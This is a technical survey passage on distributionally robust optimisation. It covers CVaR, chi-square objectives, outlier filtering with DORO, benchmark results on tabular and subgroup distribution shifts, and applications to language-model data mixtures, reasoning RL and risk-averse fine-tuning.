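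*Just Train Twice* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) needs group labels only for a small validation set. It trains a first model with regularised ERM and uses that model's mistakes on the training set to guess which examples belong to the minority. A second model then trains with more weight on those examples. As in CVaR, the extra weight goes to examples that a model fits poorly, but here the examples are chosen before the second model starts training, whereas the CVaR weights change at every step. Liu and colleagues report that alternating between updates of two models tends to destabilise training, and that their method avoids this. Nguyen's method compared favourably with this one too, including when only the validation set had group labels.

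Balancing the classes, which requires only the ordinary class labels, may account for some of the gains. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that ERM also becomes more robust across groups if one discards examples from the larger classes or samples all classes equally often. On CelebA, blond hair is the rarer class, so equal sampling already gives blond men more weight. The table has no class-balanced ERM baseline, so it cannot show how much of the 12-point gain on CelebA depends on the adversary.

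### Why wrong labels attract the adversary

A mislabelled example usually has a high loss, and its loss rises as the model improves. With two possible labels, the logarithmic loss on a mislabelled example is log 100 ≈ 4.6 if the model gives the true label a probability of 0.99, and 6.9 if it gives 0.999. The losses on most other hard examples fall during training, so mislabelled examples make up a growing part of the tail.

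Suppose that an eleventh example with a corrupted loss of 100 joins the losses 1 to 10. The average rises from 5.5 to 155/11 ≈ 14.1. For CVaR at α = 0.2, the cap on each weight is now 1/(0.2 × 11) ≈ 0.455. The losses of 100 and 10 get this weight and the loss of 9 gets the remaining 0.091, so CVaR rises from 9.5 to

(100 + 10 + 0.2 × 9)/2.2 ≈ 50.8.

The corrupted example has 9 per cent of the weight in the ERM gradient and 45 per cent in the CVaR gradient. Under the chi-square constraint with ρ = 1, it gets about 50 per cent, and the robust loss rises from 9.0 to about 52.7. The other half of the weight is spread over all ten genuine examples, from 0.03 for the example with a loss of 1 to 0.07 for the example with a loss of 10. The four hardest examples had all the weight before the corruption, so one bad label has deprived them of most of it.

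The chi-square ball protects small groups more than CVaR does for the same nominal coverage. This also makes it more sensitive to label noise, because the adversary can increase the share of mislabelled examples as much as that of a true minority.

Zhai and colleagues tested whether such examples explain DRO's poor results in practice. They trained a two-layer network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. On the original data, models trained with CVaR or chi-square DRO were less accurate than those trained with ERM, both on average and in the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between epochs. The robust loss fell steadily on training and test data, so the poor accuracy was not caused by a failure to minimise that loss.

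They then trained an ERM model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 examples. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. Randomly flipping 20 per cent of the remaining labels barely affected ERM, but made both DRO methods inaccurate and unstable again.

The flipped labels are stronger evidence than the removal of data. Accuracy on COMPAS is only about 69 per cent, so the fifth of the data that Zhai and colleagues removed must include many people who did not behave as the model predicted but whose labels may well have been correct. Removing them also makes the task easier, which would help DRO even if the dataset contained no errors.

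### Discarding the largest losses first

Zhai and colleagues propose distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO) as a remedy. At each step, the algorithm discards the fraction ε of the batch with the largest losses and applies CVaR or the chi-square objective to the rest. The discarded examples stay in the dataset and may count again in later steps if their losses fall. In the example with eleven losses, ε = 0.1 discards one example, the loss of 100, and CVaR returns to 9.5. The algorithm rounds ε times the batch size down to a whole number, so at ε = 0.01 it discards nothing from a batch of fewer than 100.

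| | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy, COMPAS | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Worst-group accuracy, CivilComments | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| Variation of average accuracy between epochs, CelebA | 11.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Variation of worst-group accuracy between epochs, CelebA | 21.5 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 13.0 |

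*Accuracy in per cent; variation is the standard deviation in percentage points.*

Worst-group accuracy improved in all six comparisons, and on COMPAS and CivilComments it rose above ERM's 68.8 and 64.6 per cent. Average accuracy fell from 83.9 to 82.2 per cent for chi-square on CelebA, although Zhai and colleagues claim that it improved consistently. The worst-group gain in that comparison was 0.6 points, far smaller than the uncertainty in either worst-group figure. The gain for CVaR on CelebA is much more convincing because the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

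DORO made training steadier, but worst-group accuracy still varied by 13 to 17 points between epochs, compared with 8.6 for ERM. The final result therefore depends heavily on picking a good epoch, and the labelled validation data were used to pick it.

Zhai and colleagues also found that CVaR and chi-square training, where α sets the chi-square radius, worked best with an α far above the share of the smallest group. On CelebA that share is about 0.008, but the best values of α were between 0.1 and 0.3. Wrong labels may explain this. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5 per cent of CelebA labels are wrong. If those examples have the highest losses, they fill more than 60 per cent of the tail at α = 0.008, but only 2 per cent at α = 0.25. A modeller who sets α to the smallest share that matters, as the theory recommends, could therefore be training mainly on mislabelled examples.

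### Telling noise from a minority

Hashimoto and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a set of corrupted examples with high losses can look just like a badly served minority, and they asked whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. DORO uses only the size of the loss, so it cannot distinguish corrupted examples from a badly served minority. If the losses 1 to 10 are all genuine, DORO with ε = 0.1 discards the loss of 10, and CVaR at α = 0.2 falls from 9.5 to about 8.6. The person behind the discarded example gets no weight, which is less than under ERM.

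This could happen on CelebA, where the smallest group makes up 0.8 per cent of the data, so ε = 0.01 is large enough to discard all of it. It evidently did not happen in the experiments, because worst-group accuracy rose. But when Zhai and colleagues varied ε at α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.005 and fell at larger values. They infer that 0.005 is close to the true share of wrong labels. Accuracy would also fall if the filter had started to discard members of the minority, and someone would have to inspect the discarded images to tell the two explanations apart.

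Zhai and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest DORO loss has close to the lowest possible robust loss on clean data. If a fraction ε of the data is bad and losses are bounded, the gap is of order ε for CVaR and √ε for chi-square, so 1 per cent of bad data may cause an error of order 0.01 for CVaR and 0.1 for chi-square. They also show that no method can improve on these orders in general. However, the theorem applies only to the model with the lowest DORO loss, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to find it.

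*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) returns to this gap and finds that the filter can fail even at estimating a mean, because outliers need not have unusual losses. Suppose that genuine data points have 10,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Nearly all of these points then lie at a distance of about 100 from the true mean. If 1 per cent of the dataset consists of outliers at a single point, also 100 from the mean, their losses look ordinary and the filter discards genuine data instead. The outliers then shift the estimated mean by about 1, however large the dataset is. Methods that search for a direction in which the data vary too much can detect such a cluster.

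According to the 2025 paper, DORO's assumptions about the loss also lead to weak guarantees in familiar problems. If there is no distribution shift and the data have a bounded fourth moment, methods from robust statistics can estimate a mean with an error of order ε^(3/4). DORO's bound for CVaR at α = 1 guarantees only an error of order ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.01, these terms are about 0.03 and 0.32.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a smoother, Bayesian form of DRO and does analyse how the combined method behaves as the data accumulate. The analysis depends on the filter removing the outliers' influence in the limit, so it doesn't cover outliers with ordinary losses.

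## Comparisons on naturally occurring distribution shifts

Most of the experiments with hidden subgroups divide one dataset into groups that the researchers already know. The training data contain examples of every group, so a method that gives rare examples more weight has relevant examples to reweight. When a model is trained on Californian census records and then used in Puerto Rico, the training data contain no Puerto Rican records, and no reweighting of the Californian records is guaranteed to resemble the Puerto Rican data.

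### New states, cities, schools and hospitals

The largest recent comparison is the August 2025 revision of WhyShift, a benchmark of tabular data that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). The revision covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of training and test distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods do no better than ordinary ones in this comparison, and the model class and its tuning matter more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

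The 2023 version used five datasets of US census and traffic records. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods on them. They tried 200 configurations of each method on each pair, more than 86,000 in total. They tested CVaR and chi-square training with Levy and colleagues' mini-batch code, then tested both objectives with the DORO outlier filter, and also tested group DRO. For each method they kept the configuration with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the source distribution, which also supplied the training data. The table shows the seven pairs they examined most closely. It gives accuracy drops in percentage points for XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees.

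| Source → target | What the model predicts | Accuracy drop | Share of drop from a changed relation between inputs and label | DRO methods on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income of $50,000 or more | 10.3 | 89% | weak |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 | 82% | competitive |
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% | competitive |
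| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | weak |
| California → Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% | weak |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | weak |
| Younger → older Californians | Income of $50,000 or more | 11.2 | 0% | competitive |

The three pairs on which DRO was competitive share no obvious feature. In two of them the relation between inputs and label changed, while in the third only the mix of ages changed, because Liu and colleagues constructed that pair by resampling.

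Tree ensembles did well on the target in six of the seven pairs, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of other methods, so Liu and colleagues suggest that they fit the source better. All the DRO methods trained small neural networks, so they differed from the tree ensembles in both model class and training objective. If model class matters more than the uncertainty set, as the 2025 revision reports, much of the gap between DRO and the trees may be unrelated to robustness.

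*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes DRO as ineffective against real tabular shifts, but it cites earlier work for this claim, so it is not independent evidence.

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health care, education, finance, public policy and voting. Each task holds out part of the population for testing, such as certain schools, regions or types of hospital insurance. They compared 19 methods, including CVaR and chi-square DRO, gave each 100 tuning trials, and selected the settings by accuracy on source data.

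No method consistently beat boosted trees on the held-out domains. If anything, the choice of tasks disadvantaged the trees, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned standard models lost accuracy. The best boosted-tree model lost between 1.25 points of accuracy (predicting income in a new region) and 34.5 points (predicting students' answers in new schools).

Some robust methods had a smaller drop in accuracy from source to target because they did worse on the source. For example, a model with 80 per cent accuracy on the source and 74 per cent on the target has a smaller drop than one with 85 and 75 per cent, but it is less accurate on both. Reports of a reduced "robustness gap" should therefore include the target accuracy.

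TableShift also used DRO to train neural networks. Gardner and colleagues briefly tried combining robust losses with networks designed for tabular data, and saw no qualitative change. Their confidence intervals account for the limited size of the test sets but not for variation between training runs. WhyShift shows how much results varied across configurations, and DRO's varied widely.

### A change in the inputs, or in what they imply

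A shift can change the inputs, the relation between inputs and label, or both. Suppose a model predicts income from age and education. If the target population has more old people but age and education predict income as before, only the inputs have changed. If people of the same age and education are now less likely to have a high income, the relation has changed. A sufficiently flexible model can be right for both populations when only the inputs change. When the relation changes, the best prediction for the same input differs between the populations, so improving the model for one may make it worse for the other.

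WhyShift separates the two with a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023):

1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.
2. Use its probabilities to reweight both datasets towards a shared input distribution, concentrated on inputs that are common in both.
3. Compare the model's error on the two reweighted datasets. The inputs now have the same distribution, so any difference comes from the changed relation.
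4. Attribute the rest of the drop to the inputs.

By this measure, the changed relation caused more than half of the drop in 87.2 per cent of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the share of pairs where this was the main cause as 80 per cent. It also gives the number of pairs that lost more than 8 points as 169, which is the total number of natural pairs, although at least one of them (New York) lost only 6.4 points. It seems clear that relation shifts predominate in these datasets, but the exact percentage is unclear.

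Missing variables can explain many of these shifts. Between California and Puerto Rico, the relation had changed most for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was the reason, and adding a variable for English proficiency from the census records reduced the accuracy drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

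So a relation shift can be an input shift in a variable that nobody recorded. This affects which kind of DRO could help. California has residents who speak little English, and an adversary that reweights whole examples can increase their weight even though the dataset doesn't identify them. Covariate-only DRO holds the relation between recorded inputs and label fixed, so it could not represent this shift unless the modeller allowed for hidden variables.

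TableShift seems to contradict WhyShift, but their findings may partly describe the same thing. In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found that the accuracy drop had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in the label mix but no clear connection with changes in the relation between inputs and label. Between California and Puerto Rico, for example, the share of people in the dataset with high incomes falls from 41 to 11 per cent, while the mix of sex and race hardly changes. If sex and race are the inputs, both the label mix and the relation between inputs and label have changed.

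### Which shifts fit inside the uncertainty set

The robust guarantee covers the target only if the uncertainty set contains it. The earlier formulas for how far a group's share can rise also work in reverse, so any recorded characteristic gives a minimum size for the set. A rise from a to b requires a likelihood ratio of at least b/a and a chi-square divergence of at least

(b − a)² / (2a(1 − a)).

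Liu and colleagues list the share of high earners and the shares of four groups, defined by sex and race, in several states. The table shows the results of applying this calculation, and its equivalent for four groups, to those shares.

| Change in the data | Minimum likelihood ratio | CVaR needs α of at most | Chi-square needs ρ of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and race, California → Puerto Rico | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.005 |
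| Income label, California → Puerto Rico | 1.52 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Sex and race, California → South Dakota | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Income label, California → South Dakota | 1.24 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Age group, younger → older Californians | 4.00 | 0.25 | 1.13 |

The first four rows are lower bounds, because other variables change as well. The demographic mix changes more than the label mix for South Dakota, and less for Puerto Rico. This fits the earlier decomposition, in which the changed relation caused 89 per cent of the drop for Puerto Rico and 65 per cent for South Dakota.

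The age row is exact because people under 25 make up 80 per cent of the source and 20 per cent of the target, and nothing else changes. The setting ρ = 1, which Levy and colleagues used in their experiments, is slightly too small to contain this shift, whereas CVaR at α = 0.1 contains it easily.

A classifier trained to tell source from target gives a stricter test because it uses all the inputs together. If it is 90 per cent accurate on both, it labels 10 per cent of source examples and 90 per cent of target examples as "target". The likelihood ratio must then reach at least 9 and the divergence at least 3.6. At 99 per cent accuracy, the minimums are 99 and about 49. Images from two hospitals could easily be this distinguishable if their scanners leave different marks. An uncertainty set large enough to contain such a shift would also contain distributions concentrated on about one per cent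 of the training data.

For relation shifts, the necessary radius depends on how uncertain the labels are in the source. If the share of people with certain characteristics who have high incomes falls from 30 per cent in the source to 10 per cent in the target, and the same change applies throughout the population, the divergence is only about 0.1. But if a label's probability falls from 99 to 50 per cent, the divergence is about 12. Census outcomes are often uncertain enough for a moderate radius to cover a large change.

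Even an uncertainty set large enough to include the real shift may not help. At ρ = 0.19, the adversary can lower the share of high earners in California from 41 to 11 per cent, as in Puerto Rico, or raise it to 72 per cent, depending on which increases the loss. If the model makes more errors on high earners, training gives them more weight, although they are less common in Puerto Rico.

### Rare groups across twelve datasets

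In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied changes in the proportions of groups. They trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each of 20 methods, they tried 16 random settings per dataset, then reran the best setting with three random seeds. The methods included CVaR but not the chi-square objective.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark is closer to the subgroup experiments than to a move between states, and it includes Waterbirds and CelebA. But it also has medical data and three datasets whose test images include groups or conditions absent from training. The main comparison uses no group labels, even for validation, so they selected models by their accuracy on the worst class.

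CVaR had an average worst-group accuracy of 57.8 per cent, against 59.9 for ERM. The average conceals large differences in both directions:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | Equal sampling of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 75.5 ± 2.2 | 70.0 ± 1.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 60.2 ± 3.0 | 74.1 ± 2.2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7 ± 3.4 | 50.2 ± 1.8 | 74.3 ± 0.4 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 48.2 ± 3.4 | 66.8 ± 0.5 |
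| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 80.4 ± 0.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 | 82.6 ± 0.6 |
| NICO++ (photographs) | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 27.8 ± 2.3 | 30.6 ± 2.3 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 59.9 | 57.8 | 64.3 |

*Worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three seeds.*

All of CVaR's deficit against ERM comes from MultiNLI and MIMICNotes. On the other ten datasets, CVaR was ahead by 0.9 points on average. Its deficits on MultiNLI and MIMICNotes and its gain on CheXpert are much larger than the variation between seeds. Its gain on Waterbirds is about twice the standard error, which is weak evidence with three runs per method.

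Equal sampling of the classes is a much stronger baseline. Its worst-group accuracy was 14 points higher than CVaR's on CelebA and 24 points higher on CheXpert. Zhai and colleagues' comparison on CelebA omits this baseline, and these results suggest that a gain over plain ERM there is not good evidence for a worst-case objective.

On the three datasets with missing groups or conditions, CVaR scored 0.4, 2.0 and 7.2 points below ERM, and the other methods also made little progress. But larger and more varied pretraining data consistently raised worst-group accuracy on images, which agrees with Zhai and colleagues' suggestion to look for a better starting point instead of better example weights.

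Yang and colleagues also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone, because across models it was negatively correlated with worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the figure for the class where that share is lowest. In an X-ray classifier, for example, fewer missed illnesses can mean that more healthy people are sent for further tests.

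WILDS (2021) and DomainBed (2020), two older benchmarks of shifts between domains, tested group DRO but neither CVaR nor the chi-square objective, so they are only indirect evidence about those two sets. DomainBed's main finding was that ERM is hard to beat when every method is tuned equally carefully. Yang and colleagues later adopted its random search over settings, and Gardner and colleagues adopted its selection on source data. In TableShift, group DRO had no consistent advantage over trees, even though it used the known domains as its groups.

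### How the choice of α and ρ changes the result

For their main comparisons, WhyShift and TableShift select settings by average accuracy on held-out source data, which tends to favour weak protection. These comparisons show what a user without target data could expect from DRO, but not whether another radius would have worked better.

How badly the rule fails depends on the shift. Across WhyShift's configurations, source accuracy explained 84 per cent of the variation in target accuracy for the shift from younger to older Californians, but only 4 per cent for traffic accidents in California and Oregon. In the accident data, choosing the best configuration on the source was therefore little better than choosing one at random. TableShift reports a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy, but this pools 15 tasks and partly reflects that some tasks are easier than others on both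 source and target.

Group labels help only if the groups are relevant to the shift. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues also used the Californian data to select configurations by the worst subgroup's accuracy and by the smallest difference between subgroups. Neither rule gave significantly different results from selecting by average accuracy. This is unsurprising because the subgroups were men and women, and the important change concerned language.

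Yang and colleagues' benchmark uses the same groups for selection and for scoring the test, so the selection rule matters far more. They compared stopping rules against an oracle that picks the point in training with the highest worst-group test accuracy. The table gives each rule's shortfall in percentage points.

| Selection rule without group labels | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of six datasets |
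|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Highest accuracy averaged over classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

Changing the stopping rule can thus affect worst-group accuracy more than most changes of training method. Worst-class accuracy works well when the neglected group belongs to a class on which the model does badly, as blond men do in CelebA. It would be less useful for a minority spread evenly over all classes.

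DRO performs best when models are selected using labelled target data. In WhyShift's comparison for Puerto Rico, selecting models this way considerably improved both DRO and tree ensembles. But a user who needs DRO because the target is unknown has no such data, so these results overstate the performance that user would get.

They can also make a method look better merely because its results vary a lot. Suppose that source accuracy is unrelated to target accuracy, and that the target accuracies of 200 configurations are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best will be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Selecting on the target therefore adds about 2.7 points for a method with a standard deviation of 1 point and about 8 for one with a standard deviation of 3 points, even if both have the same average. Liu and colleagues found DRO very sensitive to its configuration,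 so it stands to gain more from this selection than a stable method does.

Anyone with labelled target data can also train on them. Liu and colleagues added 250 Puerto Rican records to the Californian training data for five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and XGBoost. Records from the part of the population where the relation between features and label had changed most helped more than randomly chosen ones. A fair test of DRO tuned on target data would compare it with ERM trained on the same records.

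Without target data, a modeller can still make the validation set differ from the training set, as Duchi and Namkoong proposed. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), Cai and Ye identify how data are split into training and validation sets as a key problem when data change over time. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* searches for splits of the source data that differ as much as possible in chosen summary properties, and also generates synthetic test sets. Such proxies can only vary what the dataset records. The original Californian records, for example, could not be split by English proficiency because they lacked that variable.

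## Uses in training large language models

The text used to train a language model covers so many subjects that some of it usually resembles the text the model will process in use. Nobody knows in advance what the proportions will be, but reweighting the training text can represent a change in them. Researchers have used worst-case training in this way with models of up to eight billion parameters. In nearly all of this work, the adversary reweights topics, sources or levels of difficulty, because CVaR over single examples works badly on text.

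### Why the highest-loss sentences are a poor target

A language model predicts each word from the words before it, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Perplexity, the usual measure, is the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 32 equally likely words.

Some sentences have a high loss because they are garbled, and others because nobody could predict them. If the digits of a telephone number are random, no model can average a loss below log 10 ≈ 2.3 per digit. CVaR gives weight to such text even when the model has nothing left to learn from it, just as the minimax solution in the regression example followed the noisy group.

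In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained Transformers on mixtures of Yelp reviews and news sentences and tested them on reviews alone. Ordinary training on a mixture with 10 per cent reviews gave a perplexity of 43, while CVaR over sentences at α = 0.2 gave a perplexity above 80 for every mixture they tried. They attribute CVaR's poor results to its worst-case groups, which can consist entirely of disfluent sentences and match no real test set.

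### CVaR over topics

Their remedy, topic CVaR, lets the adversary change how common each topic is, but not the mix of sentences within a topic. Latent Dirichlet allocation, an automatic clustering method, sorts the sentences into ten topics, so nobody has to label them. Suppose three topics make up 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the data, and the rarer a topic is, the higher its loss. At α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply each share by at most five, so it gives half the weight to each of the two rarer topics and none to the third.

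Topic CVaR also replaces the raw loss with the excess over the best attainable loss for that topic. For example, suppose news has a loss of 4.6 and the best possible is 4.5, while reviews have a loss of 3.8 and the best possible is 3.4. An adversary using raw losses would prioritise news, but one using the excesses (0.1 and 0.4) would prioritise reviews. Oren and colleagues estimate the best attainable loss with a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous one. The estimate is crude, but an error that is the same for every topic doesn't affect the adversary's choice.

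Every training set contained the same 500,000 review sentences, plus up to 4.5 million news sentences. With ordinary training, perplexity on reviews rose from 32 with no news to 43 with the most news. Topic CVaR lowered the higher figure by 5.5 points, about half of the increase. Without the baseline, the model concentrated almost entirely on news. Topic CVaR also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, a source not in the training data.

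In the main comparison, α equalled the known share of reviews, with a minimum of 0.2 because smaller values made training unstable. The most conservative setting, 0.2, raised perplexity by only about 2 points when all the training data were reviews, so a modeller who doesn't know the share can use this setting without raising perplexity much.

The benefit may be smaller for modern models, which process long documents. Suppose a model fits reviews and other text perfectly, but gives reviews a probability of only 10 per cent. Its total log loss on a review is then at most log 10 ≈ 2.3 higher than if the text were labelled as a review. This raises perplexity by at most about 21 per cent over a sentence of 12 words, but only 0.2 per cent over a document of 1,000 words. Any larger increase on long documents must come from limited capacity or too little training.

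### A small robust model that sets the data mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to choose the proportions of the training data and then train the large model in the ordinary way:

1. Train a small reference model on the default proportions.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. The groups are the sources of the text, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, and the loss is the proxy's excess over the reference model's loss, with negative values for single tokens set to zero.
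3. Average the adversary's weights over the whole of the proxy's training.
4. Train the large model on data sampled in these proportions.

At each step, the adversary multiplies a source's weight by the exponential of its excess loss and rescales the weights to sum to one. If two sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, the weights become about 0.55 and 0.45. Adding a small uniform term prevents any source's weight from shrinking to almost zero.

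On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, proxy and reference models with 280 million parameters set the mixture for a model with 8 billion. The share of general web text rose from 11 to 61 per cent, and the share of ArXiv papers fell from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. Average accuracy on five standard question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture. The large model matched the final accuracy of the model trained on the default mixture after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, or 2.6 times sooner. Training the two small models took 8 per cent as much computation as training the large one, so the net reduction in computation is closer to 2.2-fold.

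DoReMi lowered perplexity on all 22 sources, including those whose share it reduced, so it did not sacrifice common text for rare text. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable sources both need few examples, and that extra data from the sources in between improves performance on all of them. That would make DoReMi mainly a way to use data efficiently. They tested on held-out text from the same sources and on standard tasks, but did not test a shift to a new source.

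The proxy, which is the model that minimises a worst-case objective, did not scale well. At 280 million parameters, it beat an ordinary model of the same size on 19 of the 22 sources. At one billion, it was worse on all 22, so worst-case training had not improved even the worst case. A one-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way with the proxy's source weights still beat the default on 19 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy suffers because it rescales gradients instead of resampling the data.

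The larger proxy also gave the 8-billion-parameter model a smaller improvement. It put more weight on a different web source, so the mixture depends on the proxy. On the GLaM dataset, which has only eight sources, one round of DoReMi performed no better than equal proportions. After a second round, which trained the reference model on the first round's mixture, it performed as well as proportions that other researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks.

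### Later tests and replacements

In *HERMES* (2026), which compares ways of dividing pretraining text into groups, DoReMi had a lower average score over 16 tasks than uniform weights. The paper tentatively attributes this to DoReMi favouring groups with a high proxy loss, such as fragments of scanned text and code templates, which contribute little to those tasks. The reference model is supposed to discount text that is merely hard to predict, so if this explanation is right, the discount was too small. The paper leaves open whether finer groups would reverse the result.

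The baseline seems necessary. Xie and colleagues found that the proxy's raw loss alone did not give the same gains. *ProMix* (2026), which applies a similar method to robot training data, reports that group DRO without a reference model kept concentrating weight on one source and gave the others too little.

Other methods choose the mixture without an adversary. RegMix, which both *CausalMix* (2026) and *GEM* (2026) describe, trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from the proportions, and uses the mixture with the best predicted performance. *CausalMix* also reports a comparison with DMO, which chooses proportions to minimise validation loss. Unlike DoReMi, these methods need a measure of performance to optimise, but they don't rely on the worst case being a good guide to general ability.

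### Group DRO for reasoning models

Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning uses problems with checkable answers. The model samples several answers to each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, an answer's score depends on how its reward compares with the average for the same problem. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the problem provides no training signal.

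Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort problems into ten bins according to how often, on recent visits, at least one of eight sampled answers was correct. The bins need no labels, and problems move between them as the model improves. The paper tests two methods separately:

- **Prompt-GDRO** keeps a running average of each bin's loss and gives bins with a higher loss more weight in the gradient.
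- **Rollout-GDRO** leaves the weights alone and changes how many answers the model samples in each bin, with the average fixed at four per problem.

Rollout-GDRO is closer to efficient sampling than to protection against a worst case. If a problem's gradient noise is v/n when n answers are sampled, then for a fixed total number of answers, the average noise is lowest when n is proportional to √v. For two equally common bins of problems with v = 1 and v = 9, sampling two answers per problem in the first and six in the second, instead of four in each, reduces the average noise from 1.25 to 1.

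The models were Qwen3-Base with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the training data were about 14,100 mathematics problems. The table shows pass@8, the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

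Panaganti and colleagues describe these gains as 9 to 13 per cent, which is relative to the baseline; the absolute gains are 5 to 7 points. Average accuracy over eight attempts also rose on all six reported benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in science, though sometimes only slightly. The table has no error bars, and the figures come from each run's best checkpoint, which favours methods whose results fluctuate.

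Prompt-GDRO probably does not gain by protecting the worst group. GRPO's scores for one problem average zero, so the loss built from them is also close to zero just after sampling, whether the problem is easy or hard. Later in training, the largest weights were on bins 6 to 8, which contain problems that the model had solved within eight attempts on 60 to 90 per cent of recent visits. The paper often calls these bins hard, but it defines higher-numbered bins as containing more solvable problems. The method therefore works more like a curriculum that favours problems on which the model can still make progress.

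In a small supplementary study on the MATH benchmark, single-attempt accuracy on the worst group was 33.9 per cent with GRPO and 39.6 per cent with Prompt-GDRO. Panaganti and colleagues did not systematically test any change in the distribution of problems, and they left CVaR and chi-square solvers to future work.

| Method | Largest model | Extra cost | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic CVaR | Transformer, parameter count not given | Clustering and one bigram model per topic | Reviews only, and hotel reviews from a new source |
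| DoReMi | 8 billion | 8% of the large model's training computation | Same sources, and standard tasks |
| Prompt-GDRO | 8 billion | About 0.31 seconds per step (4-billion model) | Standard benchmarks |
| Rollout-GDRO | 8 billion | About 0.40 seconds per step (4-billion model) | Standard benchmarks |

The times per step cover only the stage that computes the answers' scores and weights, which takes 0.04 seconds with plain GRPO, so they do not show how much the whole run slows down.

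### CVaR over a model's own answers

The terms CVaR and chi-square also appear in work on fine-tuning from human preferences, where they are usually unrelated to a shift in the training data.

| Use | Distribution in question | Who changes it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR or chi-square DRO over data | Training examples | The adversary | Limit the loss if the data shift |
| CVaR over outputs | The model's own answers | The adversary | Make bad answers rarer or less bad |
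| Chi-square preference optimisation | A reference model's answers | The model in training | Stay where reward estimates are reliable |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. It then trains the language model to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average reward with CVaR, the average over only the tail of lowest-reward answers. It computes the cut-off for this tail within each batch, much as the mini-batch robust estimator does.

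*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines this kind of objective as CVaR over the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose prompt A always gets a reward of 2, while prompt B gets 0 half the time and 10 the other half. At α = 0.5, this objective gives no weight to B's good answers and more weight to its bad ones, but A has no more influence than in ordinary training. CVaR over prompts would instead put all the weight on A, because its average reward of 2 is below B's 5. Training a model to improve its worst answers to each prompt may therefore still leave it performing poorly on a whole category of prompts.

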